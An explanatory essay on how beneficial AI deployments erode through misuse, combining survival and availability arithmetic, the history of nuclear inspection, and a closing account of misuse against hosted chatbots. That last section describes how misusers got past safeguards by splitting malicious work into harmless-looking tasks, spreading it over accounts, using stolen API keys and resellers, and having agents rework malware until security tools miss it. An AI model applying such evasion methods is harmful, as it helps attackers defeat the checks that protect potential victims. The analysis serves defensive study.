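# Whether beneficial uses of AI last or are eroded by misuse, and what could prevent the erosion

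## What it means for a beneficial use of AI to last

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems translate letters, write software, read medical scans and help chemists choose which compounds to test. Much of this is dual use, which means that the same knowledge or tool can serve helpful and harmful ends. A system that can write a polite letter to a landlord can also write one that appears to come from a bank. The governance of AI, meaning the rules and institutions people build around it, therefore has to address how likely a good use is to continue and whether anyone can later repair the damage where people use the technology for harm.

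Suppose a city's housing office gives newcomers an AI assistant on their phones. They photograph an official letter, and the assistant explains it in their language and helps them write a reply. The company that built the underlying model runs it on its own servers. Its contract with the city forbids any other use of the conversations, and the company has trained the model to refuse requests for forged documents. Some families keep flats they would otherwise have lost by missing a deadline. Will people in that city still have this benefit in ten years, or in fifty?

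The current software will certainly be gone by then. The company will have replaced its model many times and the city may have changed suppliers, but neither matters much if the next assistant does the same work under the same limits.

A beneficial deployment is an AI system in actual use whose effects are, on balance, good for the people it affects. The assistant that explains letters will misread some of them, but it still qualifies if it helps far more than it hurts. A laboratory demonstration or a promised cure doesn't qualify because nobody is using it yet. Erosion is the gradual or sudden loss of a deployment's benefit or of the limits that kept it beneficial. Erosion has therefore happened as soon as the company starts selling the conversations to landlords, even though the assistant still explains letters as well as it did before.

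Misuse means the deliberate use of an AI system to cause serious harm, whether by customers, thieves, owners or governments. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* similarly covers catastrophes that result from human decisions and excludes those caused by AI systems acting against their operators. Unlike the definition here, it also includes harm that nobody intended, such as a war that begins with a false alarm from a monitoring system. Lasting consequences are damage that later decisions cannot undo, or can undo only after generations. A fraud that empties ten thousand bank accounts is a large harm but not a lasting one, because the banks can refill the accounts.

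### Four routes of erosion

Some of the assistant's users will try to get past its limits. Providers use safeguards, such as trained refusals, filters, account monitoring and inspection, to make misuse harder. A fraudster may reword a request until the model complies, or ask for a forged tenancy agreement one harmless-looking paragraph at a time. Because the assistant is a hosted model, meaning it runs on its provider's servers, the provider can look for this behaviour and close the fraudster's account. He can then open another, so this kind of misuse may be frequent even if each instance is brief.

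Someone with a copy of the model doesn't need an account. A thief might steal the trained parameters from the company's servers, or the company might publish them itself, making the model open-weight, which means anyone can download, run and alter it. Whoever has a copy can train away the model's refusals, and no provider monitors how they use it. The housing office may not notice the misuse, because its own assistant works as before and the victims are strangers in another country.

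A use restriction is a rule in a contract, a policy or the model itself that forbids certain uses. An owner that wrote the rule can often rewrite it, without having to evade or steal anything. After a bad year or a sale of the firm, new managers may decide that the newcomers' letters are worth money to tenant-screening companies. The city might learn of the change from an update to the terms of service. In one of Martin's scenarios, a dominant AI company also uses its market power and persuasion tools to keep regulators away, which removes the outside check on the owner.

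Finally, governments can compel the company or take control of it. The conversations contain addresses, family ties and details of legal status, which would be useful to a police force looking for political opponents. A contract between a city and a supplier offers little protection if a statute overrides it. The first government order may even have a decent purpose. Martin describes an alliance of democracies that builds a surveillance system against mass terror attacks and rogue AI, intends it to be temporary, and never takes it down.

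These routes conflict with each other. Martin observes that many of the remedies look contradictory, because surveillance that would catch a terrorist can also expand beyond its mission. Similarly, keeping the housing assistant's model on one company's servers makes it harder to copy, but leaves more power with that company and with whichever government has jurisdiction over it.

### Why a low risk is not enough

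This section sets repair aside for now and treats erosion as final. The hazard rate is the chance per year that something that has lasted so far will end. If it stays constant at h, the chance of lasting T years is (1 − h)^T, because the deployment has to survive each year. With a hazard of 1% a year, the chance of lasting a century is about 37%. This number and those that follow illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates for any real system.

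Cutting the yearly hazard from 1% to 0.1% raises the chance that a beneficial use lasts a century from about 37% to about 90%, but the chance that it lasts a thousand years is still only about 37%. Lowering a constant hazard only lengthens the expected lifetime in proportion. *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calculates that even a one-in-10,000 yearly risk of human extinction would leave humanity a chance of about 10^−43 of lasting another million years.

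A falling hazard behaves differently. Start at 1% a year and halve it every decade. The chance of lasting is then 0.99^10 × 0.995^10 × 0.9975^10 and so on without end, and the product settles at about 82%. The first decade costs almost ten points and the second costs about half as much. After that the losses shrink too quickly to add up to a great deal. (If the hazard falls smoothly instead of in steps, the figure is about 87%.)

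Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) state the general rule in *Existential Risk and Growth*, using a model of civilisation's survival. If δ(t) is the hazard at time t, the chance of surviving indefinitely is e^(−∫δ(t)dt), where the integral, taken from now into the unlimited future, is the cumulative risk. That chance is above zero only if the cumulative risk is finite. They study human extinction or an equally complete loss, but the mathematics applies to anything that can end only once, including a housing assistant.

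So the hazard has to fall fast enough. A hazard of 1/(99 + t) in year t, for example, falls too slowly. It is 1% in the first year, 0.5% a century later and 0.25% two centuries after that, with each halving taking twice as long as the one before. The deployment is still certain to end eventually, even though the hazard never stops falling.

| Yearly hazard | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 1,000 years | Lasts indefinitely |
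|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, constant | 37% | under 0.01% | 0% |
| 0.1%, constant | 90% | 37% | 0% |
| 1% at first, each halving slower than the last | 50% | 9% | 0% |
| 1% at first, halving every decade | 82% | 82% | 82% |

Researchers have applied this reasoning to nuclear war. Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues (1989) showed in *The Probability of Nuclear War* that if the yearly risk falls by a constant factor, the eventual probability of war stays below 1, whatever the starting point. If the risk doesn't fall, or if the percentage cut itself shrinks at a constant rate, the probability goes to 1. According to The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022), Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb, calculated that a 1% risk this year, cut each year to 80% of the previous year's, adds up to about 5% for all time. Halving the risk each year from the same start would keep the total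 to about 2%, so the familiar warning the article repeats, that even yearly halving never brings the risk to zero, is true but much less alarming than it sounds.

The article's objection to coin-flip reasoning is a better one. Human decisions, unlike coin flips, are not independent. It argues that the chance of nuclear war was lower in 1963 precisely because it had been so high during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The British novelist and scientist C. P. Snow had concluded in 1960 that war within a decade was "a mathematical certainty", but the decade passed without one. For AI, this means that a hazard rate summarises what people are doing at the time, and a frightening incident can lower the rate if it prompts somebody to act.

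Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer an economic reason why the hazard might fall. As a society grows richer, extra consumption matters less to it and its own future is worth more, so it will give up more consumption for safety. The hazard may then rise while dangerous technologies arrive and decline later. In their model, a society that stayed at today's technology would face today's hazard every year forever. They acknowledge the philosopher David Thorstad's criticism that people have mostly asserted such a temporary "time of perils" without defending it strongly, but their answer relies on a planner who sets policy for everyone. An AI company has less reason than such a planner to spend on safety, because if its model leaks, most of the harm falls on other people.

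Timing also matters. If the halving in the last row of the table starts ten years late, the 82% drops to about 74%. *Survivorship curves and existential risk* explains that a single dangerous event instead reduces the chance of survival by a fixed proportion, whatever its date, as long as neither its size nor the later hazard depends on when it happens. If the sale of the assistant's owner carries a one-time 10% chance of ending the service, the 82% becomes 74% whether the sale comes in year five or year fifty.

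Uncertainty about the hazard can keep a very long life likely even when the hazard might well be high. A reply to a forum post titled *the discount rate is not zero* borrows this point from the climate economist Weitzman, who showed that the lowest plausible rate dominates over long periods. If a constant hazard of 1% a year and no hazard at all are equally likely, the overall chance of surviving a thousand years is still 50%, almost all of it from the case without hazard. This result depends on giving even odds to a world without hazard, which a sceptic will not grant.

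### Repair, and damage beyond repair

Most erosion can be reversed. A company can fix a filter, a court can strike down an order, and a city can find a supplier that keeps its promises. Let e be the chance per year that a good deployment erodes, and let r be the repair rate, the chance per year that someone restores an eroded one. In the long run, the deployment is in good condition for a fraction r/(e + r) of the time. With e = 0.2 and r = 0.8, that is 80%.

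Engineers use the same expression for pumps and generators. Golay (2005), in *Risk-Informed Operational Decision Management (RIODM)*, a lecture for engineering students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, derives it from the average cycle of a component that fails and returns to service. With the numbers above, the average cycle has 5 good years followed by 1.25 years of erosion, so 80% of the time is good (5/6.25). Rates of 0.02 and 0.08 also give 80%, but the average cycle then has 50 good years followed by 12.5 bad ones, and a family that arrives during the bad years could wait a decade for the benefit to return.

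Repair also cannot begin until somebody notices the fault. Golay analyzes this problem for standby equipment, which can break without anyone knowing until the next test. On average, a fault goes unnoticed for half the interval between tests, so the share of time the equipment is broken without anyone knowing is roughly the failure rate times half that interval. If the assistant erodes at a rate of 0.2 a year and the city audits it annually, it will be in an undetected bad state about a tenth of the time. Monthly audits bring that below 1%. But inspection has drawbacks, which Golay says include time out of service, wear and new defects that testers introduce. He rates human error as typically the most important contributor. For example, an auditor who reads newcomers' letters to check that they stay private could also leak them.

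All of this assumes that a beneficial use can be restored after it erodes. PTC's *Steady-state Availability and State Probabilities*, from a manual for reliability engineers, states that a system has a long-run availability above zero only if it has no absorbing state, meaning a state that it cannot leave once it has entered. In the example, if e stays at 0.2 and r at 0.8 but one erosion in twenty is beyond repair, the chance of permanent loss is about 0.8% a year. The chance of getting through a century without permanent loss is about 44%, and the long-run share of good time falls from 80% to zero.

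How often misuse disrupts a beneficial use of AI and whether the damage lasts are separate questions. For example, fraudsters might break one deployment about every five years, with the provider always restoring it, so that it works well 80% of the time indefinitely. Another deployment might have a 1% chance each year of a failure that nobody can reverse. For the first 22 years, the second is more likely to be working well on any given day, and it will probably have fewer incidents. But the chance that it still works falls to 37% after a century and keeps falling. Judging the two by their incident counts would therefore probably favor the one less likely to last.

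Damage can become irreparable in more than one way. Deaths can't be reversed, and a stolen model or weapon design keeps circulating after the police arrest the thief. In Martin's gloomiest scenario of spreading weapons, millions of people end up with the means of mass killing, and each attempt to rebuild is harder than the last. A government could also deliberately push r towards zero by removing the people who would repair the damage, for example by using the housing office's records to remove judges, journalists and opposition candidates. Some of these events would amount to lock-in, after which far fewer long-run futures remain likely.

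Martin's rankings illustrate how much common harms can differ from lasting ones. He rates gradual decay as highly plausible and moderate to low in severity, and stable worldwide totalitarianism as low in plausibility and moderate to high in severity. War, which he rates as moderately plausible and highly severe, worries him most. He says the scores are based on intuition, not rigorous evidence. The survey of researchers behind his scenarios dates from 2019, before the current generation of chatbots, and its respondents had a median confidence of 2 out of 7 in their own estimates. The ordering is worth keeping in mind, but the scores themselves are too uncertain to support strong conclusions.

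### Three expectations

People who write about these questions disagree mainly over whether the rates will rise or fall. Some expect erosion by default. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) gives one of their main reasons: limits on what AI models can do become less feasible as smaller and smaller actors learn to train advanced systems. If so, the hazard rises with time. The most pessimistic version of this view is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, the idea that some level of technology devastates civilisation by default.

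The same 2024 paper also makes a leading case for the second expectation, that society will adapt by preventing dangerous uses, blocking the harm or limiting its consequences, though it predicts that sufficient adaptation will take deliberate effort and considerable investment. The third expectation is that AI will make permanence technically possible. The forum reply that cites Weitzman describes AI police enforcing a ban on wars of mass destruction for billions of years, and puts the chance of reaching some such stable state above one half. AI that could enforce a good treaty for that long could also keep a dictatorship in power.

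## Civil nuclear energy under international inspection

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 might have them in the 1970s. Today nine do: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built a small arsenal and dismantled it. Governments deliberately spread civil nuclear technology for electricity, medicine and research, although they knew the same industry could make bombs. No other dual-use technology has been deliberately spread under international inspection for so long. Erosion here means that a state uses its civil nuclear material, plants or expertise to make weapons.

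### From Atoms for Peace to supplier controls

President Dwight Eisenhower opened nuclear technology to the world with *Atoms for Peace* (1953), a speech to the United Nations General Assembly. According to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Age Timeline* (1993), he suggested that the nuclear powers give weapons-grade uranium and other materials to a new international agency, which would share them with other countries for peaceful use. Governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957, but the nuclear powers kept their weapons material. The agency carried out inspections and provided technical help, while most nuclear trade went through agreements between pairs of countries.

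India showed the weakness of this arrangement. Canada supplied a research reactor and the United States supplied the heavy water it needed, both for peaceful use. Fuhrmann's dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy* (2008), describes how India then built a plant to separate plutonium from used reactor fuel, a process called reprocessing. India bought the chemical equipment in the United States and Europe and received American training. Sellers saw little reason to refuse because most people assumed reprocessing served only civil purposes. In 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from the Canadian reactor and called the test peaceful. It had promised to use the reactor peacefully, but no international inspectors checked that it did.

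A stricter system already existed by then. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, but India never joined it. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspection of all their nuclear material. The five states that had tested weapons before 1967 may keep theirs but must negotiate disarmament. Article 4 guarantees every member access to peaceful nuclear technology, which can include reprocessing and enrichment (raising the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction). Reprocessing and enrichment plants also produce weapons material, and producing that material is by far the hardest step towards a bomb. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) quotes critics who call Article 4 a "giant loophole".

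After the Indian test, the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on common conditions of sale. During the 1970s the United States opposed planned sales of enrichment or reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. Miller finds that the United States stopped the sale or tightened the safeguards, at least in part, in all five cases. From 1978 American exporters could sell only to countries that accepted inspection of every nuclear facility, including those built without American help. The suppliers' group adopted the same rule in 1992, eighteen years after the test.

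Suppliers can also loosen their conditions. A nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia that went to the US Congress in August 2026 could allow uranium enrichment on Saudi soil to just under 20%, according to *Saudi Nuclear Deal Raises Concern Over Diluted U.S. Nonproliferation Standards* (2026). The report comes from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington institute that campaigns for strict controls. Inspectors treat uranium at 20% or above as highly enriched and check it far more often, but reaching 20% already takes most of the enrichment work needed for weapons-grade uranium.

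### How inspectors check a declaration

Inspection begins when a state declares what nuclear material it has, where it keeps it and how each facility is laid out. Inspectors then visit to check that each building matches the drawings, because an extra pipe could be used to remove material.

The operator then keeps accounts, much as a bank does. Over any period, the material unaccounted for is

opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

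Suppose a plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 120 kg and ships 100 kg, so it should have 320 kg left. If inspectors measure 318 kg, then 2 kg is unaccounted for, either because somebody took it or because the measurements are slightly wrong. The method works very well for sealed fuel rods, which inspectors can count, but less well for powders and liquids. In a plant that processes 800 kg of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1% is 8 kg, which is the amount the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb.

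Seals and cameras help inspectors keep track of nuclear material between visits. An inspector who closes a container with a tamper-evident seal doesn't have to measure its contents again as long as the seal is intact. Cameras record movements of fuel while inspectors are away. Inspectors call this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge", and if it is lost, someone has to find and measure everything again.

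The IAEA bases its inspection standards on two figures. A significant quantity is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state could make a first bomb, allowing for losses during manufacture. The timeliness goal is the time within which inspectors aim to detect that this amount is missing, based on how long a state would need to turn it into a weapon.

| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
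|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Plutonium inside used fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium (below 20%) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

The one-month goal for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium follows the logic of Golay's tests on standby equipment. Inspection gives other governments a chance to react before a state that steals the material has a weapon, though it doesn't physically prevent the theft.

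The IAEA carried out more than 3,000 field verifications at over 1,300 sites in 2024, and in mid-2025 it had safeguards agreements in force with 191 states, according to an IAEA report (2025). But the strength of its assurance varies. According to a table from the JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency, the IAEA could conclude for only 75 of the 190 states under safeguards in 2024 that all nuclear material, including any undeclared material, remained in peaceful use. For most of the others, it vouched only for the material under its safeguards. It could draw no conclusion for 15 states, because their agreements still contain an outdated protocol for countries with little nuclear material.

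### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

The distinction between declared and undeclared material comes from experience with Iraq. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq secretly pursued enrichment while inspectors continued to visit its declared sites. Miller judges that Iraq was probably only a few years from a rudimentary weapons capability when the 1990–91 Gulf War led to the programme's dismantling. American intelligence had focused on the wrong route to a bomb. A 1983 CIA report found no identifiable weapons programme and judged that an Iraqi bomb by the 1990s would depend on a large foreign-supplied reactor. Fuhrmann notes that one of Iraq's enrichment methods relied on fairly simple imported equipment that many governments didn't control.

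In 1997, the IAEA's Board approved the Additional Protocol to fix weaknesses in its inspections. States that accept it declare much more, including uranium mines and research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit additional places at short notice and take swabs, which can reveal enrichment because its traces are hard to clean away. But the Protocol remains voluntary. By the end of 2024, 137 states had one in force alongside a full safeguards agreement.

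In North Korea, inspections gave warning of the weapons programme but did not stop it. The Soviet Union had trained more than 300 North Korean nuclear scientists and built the country a research reactor. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but declared its reactors only in 1992. That year the IAEA concluded that the country had probably already made enough plutonium for one or two bombs. A deal with the United States froze the plutonium programme from 1994 but later collapsed. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a weapon in October 2006. Fuhrmann correctly observes that no state has acquired nuclear weapons while a member of the treaty, but this is less reassuring after North Korea, because a member can gain the technology and then leave.

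Iran is the current test of international inspection. On 12 June 2025 it told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the United States later joined in. Nobody has inspected the plant, Weiss (2026) reports in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access*. Iran had about 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% at the time, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). That contains roughly 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. In a letter of 30 July 2025, the IAEA (2025) reminded Iran that the agency's goal was to detect the loss of even one significant quantity within a month.

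Efforts to restore inspections in Iran have started and stalled more than once. In November 2025, IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi said that inspectors had returned to many of the sites the attacks had not hit (IAEA, 2025). Israel and the United States struck nuclear sites again in a second war, which began on 28 February 2026. In June, Grossi expected inspectors to gain access to the enrichment sites under an interim deal between Washington and Tehran, according to *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume* (Pandey, 2026). Inspectors did not get that access, and Weiss reports that the IAEA's Board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September.

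By mid-November 2026 the agency had gone about 18 months without continuity of knowledge about Iran's uranium. Grossi said he could not tell where the material was or what had happened to it, the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reported in *Grossi: We Do Not Know Where Iran's Nuclear Material Is* (2026). Inspectors could visit only the power station at Bushehr. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, refused further visits until the war ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met, and said the agency probably wanted to assess how well American weapons had worked. In October, Grossi had said he saw no sign of Iran rebuilding the damaged sites, according to another Asharq Al-Awsat report (2026).

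For years, inspectors had reported Iran's stockpile of uranium enriched to 60%. They lost track of it because of a war and the Iranian government's refusal to give them access, neither of which better cameras could have prevented.

### Does civil help make weapons programmes more likely?

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, examined more than 2,000 civil nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and concluded that countries receiving peaceful help are more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed, especially if they face security threats. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raises the odds, and he holds that no assistance is "proliferation-proof".

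His dissertation from the previous year explains the analysis. Each observation covers one country in one year and includes the total number of agreements the country has received so far, because shared knowledge cannot be taken back. A Cox model, a standard method for studying the time until an event, estimates how much each factor multiplies the hazard of starting a weapons programme when the other factors stay the same. One more agreement raised that hazard by 11% and the hazard of acquiring a bomb by 12%. An enduring rivalry with another state raised the hazard of starting a programme by 868%, and a substantial industrial base by 325%.

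The direction of this result is more convincing than its size. Argentina had received 15 agreements by 1968 and 23 by 1978, when it began a military programme. Fuhrmann puts the rise in its hazard at 88%, which is eight times 11%, but effects multiply in a Cox model, so the rise should be about 130% (1.11^8 ≈ 2.3). The same calculation for Japan's 122 agreements would raise its hazard more than 300,000-fold, yet Japan never started a programme. The estimate also depends on the controls, without which an agreement adds only about 2%. The association also held with a different list of programme dates and in a model that allowed for states seeking civil help because they already wanted a bomb.

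In *Correspondence*, Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) replied to the article. Kroenig's earlier work had linked acquiring nuclear weapons to sensitive help, such as bomb designs, weapons-grade material or enrichment and reprocessing plants, but had found no such link for ordinary civil aid.

Miller asked more narrowly whether nuclear power programmes, as opposed to agreements, lead to weapons programmes. He compared countries year by year from 1954 to 2000. Those with an operating power reactor started weapons programmes at a rate of 0.17% a year, compared with 0.25% for the rest. When reactors under construction are also counted, countries with reactors have the higher rate, at 0.51% compared with 0.20%. After he allowed for wealth and industry, the odds of starting a weapons programme were still 40% higher for countries with power programmes, but the difference was far from statistically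 significant. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven.

These rates are based on very few events, about four new weapons programmes in 780 country-years (0.51%) and one in 592 (0.17%). Miller acknowledges that his tests have limited statistical power and shows that dropping Iran alone noticeably weakens the association. His stronger evidence is the order of events. Twenty-eight countries had nuclear power programmes and never pursued weapons. Of the 17 that pursued weapons from 1954 on, only Argentina had a power reactor running beforehand, and scholars dispute whether it wanted a bomb.

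Fuhrmann and Miller can both be largely right, because they cover different things. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never began to build a reactor. Miller's definition of an energy programme excludes research reactors, like the one behind India's test. Training and research equipment may well tempt some governments to pursue nuclear weapons, while a power industry that depends on foreign suppliers gives them a reason not to.

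### Inspection, alliances, cost and norms

Miller argues that nuclear power programmes make cheating easier to notice and more likely to bring sanctions. In the declassified assessments he studied, American intelligence underestimated the progress of countries pursuing weapons 51.5% of the time when they had no power programme and 14.8% of the time when they had one. The assessments of countries with power programmes were only slightly more accurate overall, because 48.1% of them were overestimates, compared with 15.2% for countries without. The United States imposed sanctions in 29% of the years in which a country with a power programme pursued weapons, compared with 8.9% for countries without one.

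Sweden began its civil nuclear programme in the late 1940s partly to prepare for a bomb. But its reactors used American heavy water, and by the early 1960s its engineers preferred a cheaper design that would run on enriched American fuel, subject to American inspection. A weapons programme would therefore have crippled the power programme. Taiwan faced a similar choice in 1977. Most officials at one meeting wanted to accept American demands because nuclear plants would soon supply half the island's electricity and the United States controlled the fuel.

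Alliances complicate this account, because the United States also threatened to withdraw military protection from Taiwan and South Korea. Miller treats such friendly countries as easy cases for his argument. The United States applied less pressure where it had other priorities. It waived its sanctions on India and Pakistan, and it never imposed any on France, whose programme predated the stricter American policy that followed China's test in 1964.

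The effect of norms is harder to isolate. In Fuhrmann's data, treaty membership is associated with a hazard of starting a weapons programme about 90% lower when one list of programme dates is used, but has no clear effect when the other is used. States that don't want weapons are also the most likely to join. Cost and difficulty matter, since industrial capacity is among the strongest predictors in both authors' work, but many countries that could afford a bomb have never tried to build one.

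With so few cases, nobody can say precisely how much inspection did to keep civil nuclear programs from being used for weapons. Most plausibly, it mattered mainly because powerful governments were ready to act on what inspectors found. In North Korea, those governments were warned but still failed to stop the weapons program. Dependence on foreign nuclear supplies was a large part of why Sweden and Taiwan gave up their weapons efforts, and inspection was a condition of getting those supplies.

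There is also some sign that countries began to pursue nuclear weapons less often after 2000. If 17 countries began between 1954 and 2000, the rate was about one every three years. At that rate, there was only about a 4% chance of no new cases from 2001 to 2009, yet the data Miller uses contain none. Secret programmes may take years to come to light, so this is suggestive at best. Miller calls the old fear of proliferation a partly self-defeating prophecy, because officials who believed it built the controls. Kennedy's warning and Snow's confident prediction of nuclear war may both have failed to come true because people acted on them.

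### What carries over to AI

Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) draws lessons for AI agreements from the history of nuclear inspection, including the violations by Libya and North Korea. The comparison works best where AI depends on physical things. Training a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time) takes thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make, and data centres that use a great deal of electricity. Inspectors could count chips and search for undeclared sites. But they would learn less from counting chips than from accounting for plutonium, because the same chips can train a translation system or a tool for attacking computer networks.

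The provider of a hosted AI model can also cut off a government that depends on it, much as Taiwan's suppliers could cut off its reactor fuel. This dependence restrains customers but not the supplier. The nuclear system has the same gap, since the five recognised nuclear powers accept inspection only where they volunteer it. The gap is more serious for AI, because the companies and governments that control frontier models are among those who could misuse them.

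Material accounting doesn't work for the trained model itself. If someone takes 8 kg of plutonium, the plant has 8 kg less and the next inventory can reveal it. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so the accounts still balance. A one-month detection goal makes sense only because turning plutonium or uranium into a weapon takes time, whereas a copied model can be in use the same day.

Nuclear knowledge is a closer parallel to AI models, because both spread by copying and cannot be recalled. The danger has been limited because a person with the knowledge still needs the nuclear material, but that barrier has weakened. Miller cites research by Scott Kemp showing that a country with fairly modest skills could build gas centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium, with almost no detectable traces, and that most countries that developed them on their own did so unnoticed. Inspectors at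 least know that such a country still needs uranium and a building for the centrifuges. The equivalent for a copied AI model is ordinary computer hardware, which is already in use all over the world.

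## Misuse of chatbots and agents that companies can monitor

The most widely used chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are hosted models, so their providers have a kind of control that Canada never had over the reactor it supplied to India. The same companies also sell agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, for example by writing and running their own programs. Agents can do many hours of skilled work, which attracts criminals and spies as well as legitimate users.

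### What each layer can see

Developers protect hosted models with several imperfect safeguards, so that a later one may stop what an earlier one misses. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) calls this defence in depth.

The first safeguard is training the model to decline harmful requests, but whether it declines depends on what the user reveals in the conversation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an Iranian malware developer who used the company's Claude models. Claude refused the developer's openly malicious requests nine times out of ten, but the safeguards worked less consistently once the developer divided the project into small, ordinary-looking programming jobs.

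Classifiers are separate AI systems that check the user's messages and the model's answers. They can block an answer the model would otherwise give, but like the model, they rely only on the text. For example, a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to ask for price quotes, look up suppliers and draft tender documents for goods with military uses, and each request to Claude looked ordinary on its own.

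Account monitoring covers what a customer does over days or weeks, so it can reveal a plan that no single conversation does. It works poorly when the provider doesn't keep the conversations, as with some customers who use "zero data retention" services. Thieves can also steal an honest customer's API key, the code that lets a company's software use the model at that company's expense. The provider then sees the thief's requests under the company's name.

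Identity and regional checks rely on evidence such as phone numbers, payment cards and internet addresses. Anthropic bars users in some countries, including China and Russia. People there get around the ban by sending their traffic through servers elsewhere or by buying access from resellers, who open accounts in bulk under false identities and mix many customers' requests.

Banned users keep everything they have already made with the model, and they can also come back. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind one platform that evaded its regional limits, and the operator regained access within days.

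Companies also share intelligence, because each sees only part of an operation. An AI provider may notice someone drafting propaganda but not see what happens to it after publication, while a social network sees the posts but not how they were drafted. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Wagner mercenary group.

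In practice, the failures of refusals, classifiers and monitoring are related. Dividing a project into harmless-looking pieces weakens both refusals and classifiers, and spreading the pieces over several accounts weakens monitoring as well. If each layer missed one attempt in ten and their failures were unrelated, only one attempt in a thousand would get past all three, but related failures let more through.

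### Looking for 1,200 people among 1.2 billion

When offenders are rare, even a very accurate safeguard can flag far more innocent users than offenders. Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users and one in a million of them, or 1,200 people, intends serious harm. A check that catches 99% of them misses 12. If the same check wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent users, it flags 1.2 million of them, or about a thousand for every offender it catches. These rates are assumptions chosen to favor the safeguard.

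The company can hardly ban everyone on that list. It could run a second check on the flagged accounts only, with the same error rates and unrelated mistakes:

| | Intend serious harm | Innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | 1,200 | about 1.2 billion |
| Flagged by the first check | 1,188 | about 1.2 million |
| Flagged by both checks | 1,176 | about 1,200 |

About half the people on the final list are now real offenders, and the list is short enough for human investigators to go through. But the number of offenders missed has doubled from 12 to 24, because an offender now needs to pass only one of the two checks to stay off the list.

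Running the first check again every week has a similar drawback. If its errors were unrelated from week to week, it would catch nearly all of the 12 a week later, but over a year it would also flag about 5% of innocent users at least once, or some 60 million people. The errors are probably related, though, because someone who disguises their work well enough to escape one week will probably escape the next. The people who remain undetected will therefore tend to be the most skilled.

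### What Anthropic caught in 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and illicit distillation (secretly copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). The offenders used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Apart from one distillation case, Anthropic found no misuse of its more capable Fable and Mythos models. This may be because Fable has stricter safeguards and the general public can't use Mythos, but Anthropic may also have failed to detect some misuse.

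The biggest change since earlier reports is that AI carries out more of the attack. In most of the cyber operations, Claude ran commands on the victims' systems or coordinated other agents that did, rather than only giving explanations or code to a hacker who did the rest.

One of these operations appears to be Russian state espionage. Attackers normally have to stop and write a new version of their malware once security software can detect it. This group used AI agents to test its malware against security products and keep rebuilding it until the products no longer detected it. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It copied mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components and stole over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency.

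Using stolen API keys, a single French-speaking activist attacked 42 organisations, including European political parties and media outlets, and broke into at least 14 of them. The stolen data included about 140,000 records that revealed people's political opinions. The activist then built a search engine for looking up people connected with the targeted movement.

None of the attacks depended on a new kind of technique. Anthropic argues that AI now lets one operator do what used to take a skilled team. People still chose the targets and decided what to do with the stolen data. In several of the most serious breaches, a person directed every step, so more AI autonomy doesn't always mean more harm.

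In the most alarming weapons case, a group in northern Yemen had programmes for a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 km, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glider. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in place of software engineers to write guidance and control software. It ran several copies at once, including one to write code, another to do research and a third to review the code. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but the group hid its purpose and divided the work among sessions, and some requests got through.

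The group test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, because within hours the group's members were asking Claude what went wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever fielded a working weapon. It banned their accounts, which may have slowed the programme, but by then the group had built simulation software that works without Claude.

In another case, freelancers in Russia used Claude to write software for a swarm of explosive drones designed to choose targets, including people, and detonate without human approval. They tested it in simulation and loaded some of the code onto circuit boards. Anthropic linked nine accounts to them. Eight had done only ordinary freelance work, so an investigator who reviewed those eight alone would have found no reason to ban them.

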